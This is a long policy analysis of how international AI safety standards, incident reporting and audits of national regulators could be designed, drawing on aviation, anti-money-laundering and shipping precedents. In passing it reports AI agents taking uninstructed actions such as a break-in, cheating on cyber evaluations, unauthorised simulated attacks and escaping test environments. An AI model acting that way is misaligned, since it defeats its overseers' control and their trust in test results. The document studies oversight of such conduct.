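Agreeing on a scale would take some work, as US guidance from October 2026 shows. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near-miss is an event with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify as a control incident, though California might not have required anyone to report it. But if a criminal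 tricks an agent into stealing the same files, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions, so the theft is not primarily a control incident. An international register would need a separate category for such cases, or countries would count the same damage differently.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies' guidance is voluntary. OpenAI wrote that its proposed international standards also "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models." Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law.

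This makes the plan much easier for states to accept. It also leaves out the most important decision about a model that looks dangerous, which is whether anyone can stop its release. OpenAI correctly cites aviation as a field in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority, but the Chicago Convention also requires aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and their pilots to have licences. ICAO's standards work partly because national authorities can refuse to issue these documents.

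*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI supported compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, a US body that could recommend safeguards but not block a release. In another policy statement, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Shared measurements could show that a company had reached such a point, but without an authority that could act on them, the company itself would still decide whether to stop.

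### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While governments discussed these ideas, three developers started to organise a body of their own. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

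The White House considered a similar plan and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's report in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

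OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed sources who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by December 2026.

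The planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for its growing workload, and it was unclear how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. Stan notes that nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers.

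FINRA is only a partial precedent for this plan because it works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it. The developers' authority would copy FINRA's industry funding but have no such supervisor. It would also be American, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded US body as an arbiter of international standards. The authority's test methods could still be useful to them as drafts.

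### Would developers write rules to suit themselves?

Industry capture occurs when companies gain control over the content of the rules meant to restrain them. The Council on Foreign Relations uses credit ratings as a comparison. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and this arrangement destroyed public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. An AI developer that pays for a standard has a similar interest in a test its model will pass.

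There are already some signs of this in AI. OpenAI's international plan excludes every measure that could delay a release. The founders of the Standards Authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round. If those developers later had to follow standards they had no part in writing, the founders could gain a commercial advantage from requirements that only large companies can afford.

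The companies have also made proposals that would burden themselves. Hassabis wanted testing to become a condition of market access, and OpenAI supported compulsory evaluation. These proposals may still be self-interested, because compulsory testing also raises costs for smaller rivals, but they are hard to explain if the developers' only aim is to avoid regulation.

The best argument for letting developers help write the standards is that the relevant expertise is increasingly in the private sector. Their engineers see failed training runs, internal incidents and half-finished models long before outsiders do. A committee without them could require a test that AI agents can easily cheat on or a safeguard that cannot be installed. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a related case for self-regulation. It supports the White House's voluntary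 commitment with leading AI companies because they can adapt it as the technology changes, and because the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish companies that break a public promise.

Such enforcement would hold a company only to what it promised, even if the promise was too weak. Each company would also choose its own auditor, which would recreate some of the problems with credit ratings. The expertise gap is also smaller than the defence suggests, because outsiders can find misbehaviour in models when they have access. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

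The defence is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Developers know best how an agent might exploit a scoring program, so they should help write the test procedure. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept from a model that could help someone make a weapon. A standards body can give them a large role in writing tests without giving them a large role in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

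### Balanced panels, published dissent and separate funding

A drafting panel can include developers without letting them control it. For example, if developers, government institutes and independent experts each hold five of 15 seats, and a text needs ten votes, the developers cannot pass or block a text by themselves. With a sixth vote, they could block one. The experts' independence therefore matters, because an academic whose laboratory depends on an AI company's grants may vote much as the company's employees do.

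FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. The AI body should therefore check its public members' income and job offers every year, and bar them from working for a covered developer for a period after they leave. A year would be a reasonable start, since developers are the main employers in the field and a long ban would discourage good candidates.

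Publishing dissents would help governments judge the panel's compromises. If the panel required safeguards once a model completes half of its simulated attacks, but four members wanted the threshold set at a fifth, the panel should publish both figures with the reasons for each. A cautious state could then adopt the stricter threshold without repeating the research. Companies lobbying against a rule would quote dissents that favour them, but they already pay for research to support their lobbying, and a signed dissent at least shows who holds the view and why.

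The Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating the funding of safety specifications, test infrastructure and evaluations. Only non-industry money would pay for writing the specifications, while companies could pay for shared testing tools. An international body could fund the drafting from member states' contributions, with a cap on each state's share so that the largest contributor does not gain the influence companies would have had. This would cost governments more than an industry-funded body, but drafting needs far less computing power than testing, and conflicts of interest do the most harm in drafting.

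### Speed against breadth

Three companies can agree on a test in weeks, but they would have no authority over other developers, who could reasonably distrust the test. Broader groups have more legitimacy but take longer to agree.

The Paris declaration of November 2026 is in the middle. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, in agreeing to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The group could still begin drafting at once, and two of its companies are among the leading developers.

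Britain is trying a broader route through the Group of 20, which includes both the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to ratify a global AI agreement at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Even if that succeeds, leaders are more likely to approve principles than test procedures, so the technical standards would still have to be drafted. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold in the two years ICAO usually needs for a standard and 216-fold in the three years ISO needs.

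The network of institutes could publish test methods and incident categories as provisional standards once two or more members had reproduced the results, without waiting for a treaty. Speed matters most for these standards because they cost states little and improve with use. Thresholds that trigger expensive duties should go to a council vote, since competitive pressure is strongest there and broad agreement among states matters more than speed.

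A council modelled on ICAO's could keep that vote small and still acceptable to outsiders. The Chicago Convention reserves ICAO Council seats for the most important states in air transport, the states that contribute most to its facilities, and states that ensure every major region is represented. An AI council could seat the countries with frontier developers, those that host or supply large data centres, and regional representatives of all other countries.

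## How states would put the standards into national law

A council vote would not by itself bind any company. Suppose the body adopts a standard under which developers must report within 72 hours whenever an AI agent leaves its test environment. Each member state would still have to make the report compulsory, set up a channel for receiving it, give an authority the power to investigate, hire people who can understand the findings, and set a penalty for failing to report.

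### From an international standard to a company's duty

A national law can refer to a particular edition of the standard or to whichever edition is current. With a fixed edition, companies know what they must do, but the legislature has to act every time the body revises the text. With the current edition, the law updates automatically, but a foreign committee can then change national law without a vote in parliament, which many legislatures would not accept. A reasonable compromise is for the law to state the general duty and let a national regulator adopt each new edition unless the legislature objects within a few weeks.

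California already refers to outside standards in a small way. By January 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register and describe their procedures. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these descriptions must refer to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST, the US standards agency.

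The authority also needs powers over the company. Martino Lena notes that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In the 72-hour example, it could ask for the agent's logs, repeat the test and press for better containment. California's SB 53 provides weaker oversight. It holds companies to the safety commitments they publish, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep those commitments. The state therefore has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

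National law needs to say how soon developers must report an incident, as well as to whom. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law will give them 72 hours, and the EU's Code of Practice gives them between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline, but an early report will often be wrong about the cause. The international standard could therefore require a brief first notice and a full account later, so that other states can look for signs of the same intrusion in the meantime.

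Penalties differ far more than deadlines do. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that developer's revenue. A company might reasonably pay such a fine rather than delay a profitable release.

States can also use older laws. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. General laws like these can cover conduct that a specific AI law does not. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it may be years before other developers learn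 from it how securely they should have run their tests.

### The existing regimes compared

The table compares five regimes. The row for China covers its 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, groups it with the laws of California and New York because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

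| Regime | Main duties | Who checks | Powers | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, protect the models, report serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, request corrective measures | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
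| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services (reports), attorney general (enforcement) | Sue the developer | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the financial regulator, attorney general | Assess developers, sue them | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
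| China, interim measures | Control content; for services that can sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Inspect, order corrections, suspend a service | Fines under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | August 2023 |
| UK | None in law; developers give AISI access by agreement | AISI | None over developers | None | November 2023 |

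Three duties recur in the EU and the American states: developers must write down how they manage severe risks, disclose how they assessed a new model, and report serious incidents. These would make a good common minimum, because the largest developers already have to do all three somewhere.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a longer list for a US federal law, adding protection of unreleased model weights and an annual independent audit. OpenAI would have to follow these rules, so at least one large developer considers them acceptable. But audits are not yet common enough to include in a minimum set of requirements. California now regulates who may audit AI systems but, as Mondaq notes, does not require developers to hire an auditor.

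Some differences between national rules are harder to reconcile than reporting deadlines. China's interim measures apply to services offered to the public, so they exclude models that developers use only for internal research. California, by contrast, asks large developers to assess internal use. The Chinese rules also restrict the political content a model may generate, which no Western government would accept as part of a safety standard.

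Secrecy causes another conflict. US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch errors. Other countries could not rely on these decisions because they cannot see the threshold.

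The United States has a further difficulty because it is a federation. Only the federal government could join an international body, but its testing process is voluntary, and the binding laws are state laws. OpenAI suggests that Congress adopt the common elements of the state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. This would give the body one American regulator to deal with, and would also stop California from setting stricter rules on those risks than Congress does.

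### Putting SB 53 into practice

Singer and colleagues offer guidance on implementing SB 53 in a Carnegie study published in November 2026. The law had been in force for less than a year, so the study does not measure compliance. They describe a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in a bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks their claims.

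The study identifies three early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. The level of detail is hard to set because the law holds companies to their own promises. A vague framework is nearly impossible to violate, but if the state insists on detail, a cautious legal department may promise only what the company already does. A common international standard would reduce this problem by setting a minimum that companies cannot negotiate down.

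California also has to decide how to sort incident reports. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. A small office that received 80 reports without an agreed severity scale could spend its time on the best-written ones and miss the most dangerous.

Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Few people can do this work, as their own careers suggest. After the study, one of them joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another joined Anthropic.

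California officials have reached similar conclusions. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The experts he convened reported in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists their recommendations, which include a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, mandatory independent testing, and the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

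The experts also want California to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. An auditor that annoys a developer may now lose the next contract, and Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The experts also recommend that California refer to international standards when it writes its own, so a standards body could influence Californian law without federal action.

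None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for bills the legislature had not passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised independent verification and "real shutdown authority".

### Why capacity matters as much as law

OpenAI's proposal for compulsory evaluations before release would give CAISI a fixed deadline. If CAISI ran out of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could finish one evaluation a month and developers submitted two models a month, half the models would go out unevaluated without anyone breaking the law. Dropping the deadline would avoid this, but then a government could block a company's product for months by underfunding the testers.

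CAISI's position suggests that this risk is real. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan. The UK's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, but in the documents they published about their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This measure is imperfect because CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

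The two institutes also differ in influence. Neither can give orders to developers, but AISI works closely with other British agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. CAISI tested Anthropic's models days before the US government restricted them in June 2026, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department named Arvind Raman acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The organisation began as the US AI Safety Institute and, since its latest change of name, is abbreviated CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration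 planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The move could give the testers the influence they lacked, but it could also make their findings easier to overrule for political reasons, and foreign governments would then trust those findings less. A bill in Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, while a broader draft would authorise $100 million. The legal status may matter more than the increase to $20 million, since it would protect CAISI from the next reshuffle.

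Other countries have similar gaps. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Most countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The assessment used only public information and may have missed confidential arrangements, but its results are consistent with the UN panel's finding that most governments cannot assess the most capable models.

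### The voluntary White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

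The accord includes developers that stayed out of other initiatives, such as Meta, which did not sign the Paris declaration. It also came within months of the July break-in, much sooner than legislation would have. But it is not legally enforceable, and an auditor who checks that a system works as its designers intended may not ask whether the design is safe. To turn the accord into a national version of an international standard, the government would have to specify the audit, decide who is qualified to carry it out and require companies to act on the results.

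### What a standards body could supply

A small ministry could start from a model law, a template with blanks for the regulator's name, the size of the fines and the courts that hear appeals. The standards body should write several versions, because one country may want to extend the powers of a strong telecoms regulator while another may prefer to create a new agency. Copying a California statute that the attorney general enforces through lawsuits would work badly in a country whose attorney general cannot bring them.

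New officials should train on real models, for example by spending a few months at an established institute testing an open-weight model. The trainers could then give them records of past tests, some containing runs in which the model cheated, and see how many of those runs they catch. Officials who miss cheating in these records are unlikely to spot it in a company's report.

Shared test suites would save each country from writing its own, but a test loses its value if developers train their models on the answers. The body could publish 100 sample tasks and keep 400 secret, with each institute drawing a different set for each evaluation. The body would have to limit who can see the secret tasks, especially those on biological weapons, and some members would resent being denied access.

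Mutual recognition would let one state accept another's evaluation instead of repeating it. The United States and the EU already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. For AI, states should accept each other's evidence, but each government should decide how to act on it. If Britain's AISI found that a model completes 55 percent of simulated attacks, Canada could accept the figure and still demand stricter safeguards than Britain. OpenAI wants common standards so that auditors' work in one jurisdiction counts in others, which would save developers money.

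The disadvantage is that fewer people look for mistakes. Suppose a single evaluation misses a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time. Two independent evaluations would both miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If institutes recognised each other's results and repeated one evaluation in five at random, the average chance of a miss would be:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%

Repeating evaluations at random would catch few extra dangers directly, although it would expose a careless institute over time. The most capable models should always have two evaluations, preferably by institutes that use different methods, since two teams running the same flawed test would probably make the same mistake. One evaluation should be enough for other models.

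Countries with no frontier developer could share an evaluation service. Suppose that testing a model takes six specialists five weeks and that 12 important models appear each year. That is 360 specialist-weeks a year, or eight full-time staff who each work 45 weeks. If 40 countries each did the work alone, they would need 320 specialists in total, and there may not be that many willing to work for governments. A shared service could hire 24, three times the minimum, to allow for illness and urgent cases.

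Getting access to models would be the main problem. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give even AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer would find it easier to refuse one small country than a service that acts for 40 markets, but the service would be much more useful if those countries made access a legal condition of sale. Until then, the service could test models after release, examine open-weight models and help its members interpret other institutes' evaluations.

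### Do common rules ignore different values?

Critics of common rules can argue that national AI laws differ because societies want different things. European legislators give more weight to fundamental rights, many American politicians fear that regulation will slow innovation, and the Chinese government wants control over public information. A single standard could impose the preferences of the countries that dominate its drafting, and smaller states would have the least power to change it.

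A minimum standard avoids most of this conflict because it lets states require more. The EU could keep its rules on fundamental rights and China its content rules, as long as both also required developers to test for severe dangers and report serious incidents. The values behind these basic duties are similar. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Chinese companies as well as British and French experts, recommend testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. This suggests that people from very different political systems can agree on what to test, though they wrote as scholars, not for any government, so it does not show that the Chinese or British government would sign a treaty.

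A minimum standard does not settle which law takes precedence when a developer cannot obey two states' laws at once. For example, one state might require a developer to hand over test results that another state has classified. The body would need an explicit rule for such cases, for instance that states may withhold the details of an attack but must disclose that a model crossed the threshold.

Lobbying can also turn a minimum standard into a maximum. OpenAI's proposal to override state laws would do this within the United States, and companies may tell other governments that any rule stricter than the international standard is an unfair burden. The agreement should state that members may adopt stricter rules, and the standards body should publish examples of countries that have done so.

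## How the body could check states

A government can copy an international standard into its law and then do little to enforce it. To catch this, the standards body would have to examine how each member's regulator works in practice. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify a state's oversight system and leave individual companies and models to national regulators.

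### Certifying the regulator

In one version of the plan, a state would need a licensing system to earn its certificate. Its regulator would license large data centres, companies that train models above a compute threshold, and the development and release of those models. The suggested thresholds are 10^24 FLOP of training compute for models, a tenth of the EU's figure, and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. The organisation would check whether the state had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Certified states could then refuse AI products from uncertified ones.

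If a developer claimed that a new model could not carry out a long cyberattack, the organisation's auditors would review the regulator's work rather than test the model themselves. They would check how the regulator had judged the developer's test, whether the regulator's staff were competent, and what it did if the claim was false.

Trager and colleagues prefer certification to direct inspection mainly because inspectors learn secrets. A thorough safety evaluation may require access to a model's internals and training methods, and an inspector from a rival country could take home the model's algorithms and settings. Hackers could also steal the inspectors' records. Under certification, this knowledge stays with the developer's own government. Certification should also be faster, because a national regulator can act against a company at once, whereas the IAEA refers nuclear violations to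 the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree.

The disadvantage is that the auditors know little more than the regulator does. If a company hides a bad test result and the regulator misses it, the regulator's file will still look complete. A government that wants its leading company to win may also prefer not to examine it too closely. The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore take a project out of the audit by moving it to the defence ministry.

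If a small state cannot afford its own technical agency, the organisation could inspect its companies on request, and the state would impose any penalties. But the organisation would later have to certify a state whose inspections it had carried out itself, so outside auditors, for example from national AI safety institutes, should handle those cases.

### Three working models

The plan borrows from ICAO, FATF and IMO. ICAO gives each state a score, FATF rates states and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses, and IMO sends each state a list of problems to correct, but none of them issues a certificate.

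ICAO began its safety audits in 1999. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes eight "critical elements" of a state's oversight system. Five are things the state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and guidance and tools for them. The state then carries out the other three, which are licensing people and companies, monitoring them and resolving safety problems.

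In those years the auditors worked from 790 standard questions. Each question concerns one critical element in one of eight areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. If the state cannot produce enough evidence of compliance, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory". They then calculate a score called effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

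A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70 percent. The world average was 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which matter most for operational safety.

In the most serious cases, ICAO can declare a significant safety concern, meaning that a state may be unable to properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services. ICAO reports that it identified eleven such concerns between 2022 and 2024, and that nine were still open at the end of that period. A declaration is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

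FATF separates laws from results more sharply. Its evaluators rate a country's technical compliance with 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. They rate effectiveness separately, against 11 outcomes. A country with an excellent law against money laundering that never convicted anyone under it would do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

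FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. A country on the grey list has promised to fix specific problems by agreed dates while FATF monitors it more closely, as FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains. The black list is for high-risk countries, and FATF asks its members to take precautions against them. After FATF removed four countries from the grey list in October 2026, 18 remained on it and three were on the black list (Iran, Myanmar and North Korea), according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*.

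IMO's audits are the least public of the three. They became compulsory in 2016, and each member normally undergoes one every seven years. The auditors examine how a state carries out its duties for the ships on its register, its ports and its coast.

| | ICAO | FATF | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the state | ICAO staff and experts on loan from members | Experts from other countries, with FATF staff | Auditors whom member states nominate |
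| Rating | A percentage, overall and by area | Four grades for each recommendation and each outcome | No overall score |
| What the public sees | Scores by technical area | Full reports and both lists | Anonymous summaries, or the full report if the state agrees |
| After a bad result | A plan of corrections, which ICAO verifies; other states may ban the country's airlines | An action plan and possible listing; banks and investors may become wary | A plan of corrections; other states may detain the country's ships or refuse them entry |

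An AI body should ask every state a standard set of questions, as ICAO does, so that auditors treat states alike. It should also rate effectiveness separately, as FATF does. It should not copy IMO's secrecy, because a country that relies on another's evaluations needs to know how good the other country's regulator is.

Certification also requires a pass mark, which should depend on a short list of essential questions rather than a high overall score. Only 86 states scored 75 percent or more on ICAO's audits (ICAO, 2025), so a pass mark of 75 percent would exclude more than half of its 193 members. A high overall score can also hide a failure on an essential question. The overall score could instead guide technical assistance.

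Assistance makes a bad audit result easier for a state to accept. A 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan revealed a significant safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then trained officials there, and the country resolved the concern.

### Whether audits change what states do

Some governments respond strongly to a bad audit. In 2023, ICAO's auditors marked 53 questions about Nigeria's airports unsatisfactory, giving the country a score of 57.5 percent in that area. By April 2026 its preliminary score for airports was 95.16 percent, and its overall score had risen from 70.23 to 91.45 percent, according to the aviation magazine African Pilot (2026). Nigeria's own airports authority announced the new scores and had an interest in reporting good news, but ICAO had sent a team to check the corrections.

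Nigeria is not typical. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that 50 had improved, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 had got worse, by an average of 15.34. Across all 89, the average change was a gain of 4.94 points. A country's oversight can therefore get worse after an audit, so an AI body would have to check again even where the first result was good.

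The scores also show that states improve their rules more readily than their enforcement. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that a state sets up, but by only about 3.7 points for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. The gap was wider in western and central Africa, where the score rose from 55 to 78 percent for regulations and from 29 to 36 percent for resolving safety problems.

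This is partly because officials prepare for the audit. In air navigation, ICAO found that officials often wrote technical guidance to mirror the audit questions, without explaining what an inspector should verify or how. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) describes new training that teaches auditors to tell whether people use a process or it merely exists. As with its test suites, an AI body could publish most of its audit questions and keep some practical exercises secret until the visit.

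Showing that audits prevent accidents is harder. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. But ICAO had no audit programme for 55 of those 75 years. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. It credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. A better study would compare states whose audit scores improved with similar states whose scores did not. Even that could mislead, because a government with more money can pay for better inspectors while its airlines buy newer aircraft.

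The best-known estimate of FATF's effect, from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, is that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Countries that FATF lists often have other problems that deter investors, so the study used machine learning to choose which economic differences to adjust for. If it missed some of those problems, the estimate is too high. A much smaller loss would still give a finance minister a strong reason to act.

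Monaco is an example of that action. FATF put it on the grey list in 2024 and urged it to make prosecutions easier and confiscate more suspicious assets. Monaco created a new offence of presumed money laundering, and its convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia. FATF removed it from the list in October 2026. The convictions are better evidence than the new law because they show that prosecutors used their powers, but they do not show how much money laundering remained.

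Poorer countries often pass the required laws without applying them effectively. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But in October 2026 FATF's president said that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The figures cover different groups of countries and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a country can pass laws without having the investigators, courts and data to use them. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that FATF has agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that those countries can start with the most important reforms.

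### Politics and weak registries

Governments may object that a listing decision is political. FATF's member governments decide together, and they have allies and rivals among the countries they judge. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on the black list despite Ukraine's requests. Ukraine can see this as members protecting a powerful country. But Russia had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, so blacklisting it because of the war could also have looked political.

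An AI body could reduce this problem by letting a technical panel apply published criteria and requiring the council to give written reasons and reach a two-thirds vote to overrule it. The panel would still depend on governments for money and access. But powerful states sometimes accept such scrutiny. FATF adopted its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

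States can also delay an audit. ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request in the three years to 2024, and another seven in 2025. It now tells its members the reasons. If a state keeps postponing, ICAO can demand information and eventually declare a significant safety concern. An AI body should have a similar rule, because a government is most likely to postpone when its regulator is in trouble.

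Another weakness in shipping is that an owner can register a ship in a country with which it has little connection, so a registry can attract business through lax checks. IMO's audits put pressure on such registries, and port inspections catch some substandard ships, but the incentive remains. Moving data centres and researchers would be harder for a frontier developer than changing flags is for a shipowner, but the developer could still set up a subsidiary in a lenient state and register its models there. Certification should therefore depend on where a developer trains, tests and stores its models, and a developer that does this work in three countries should need all three to have certified regulators.

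### A sample audit

Suppose a state hosts one frontier developer and has adopted the international standards, including the 72-hour rule for reporting escaped AI agents. The auditors could begin with these five questions, which follow ICAO's critical elements.

| Question | Evidence that the rule exists | Evidence that the regulator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator inspect test logs, repeat a test and stop a release? | The law and its exceptions | An order that it has issued, or a timed exercise with the developer |
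| Can its staff interpret a capability evaluation? | Staff numbers, qualifications and training records | Their performance on ten old test records, three of which contain cheating |
| Did it check the developer's claims about the latest model before release? | The developer's report and the regulator's decision | Dated results from tests that the regulator repeated |
| Does it learn of serious incidents within 72 hours? | The reporting rule and the regulator's incident register | A comparison of the register with the developer's internal security log |
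| Does the developer correct the problems that the regulator finds? | A list of warnings and orders | One problem, followed from its discovery to a successful retest |

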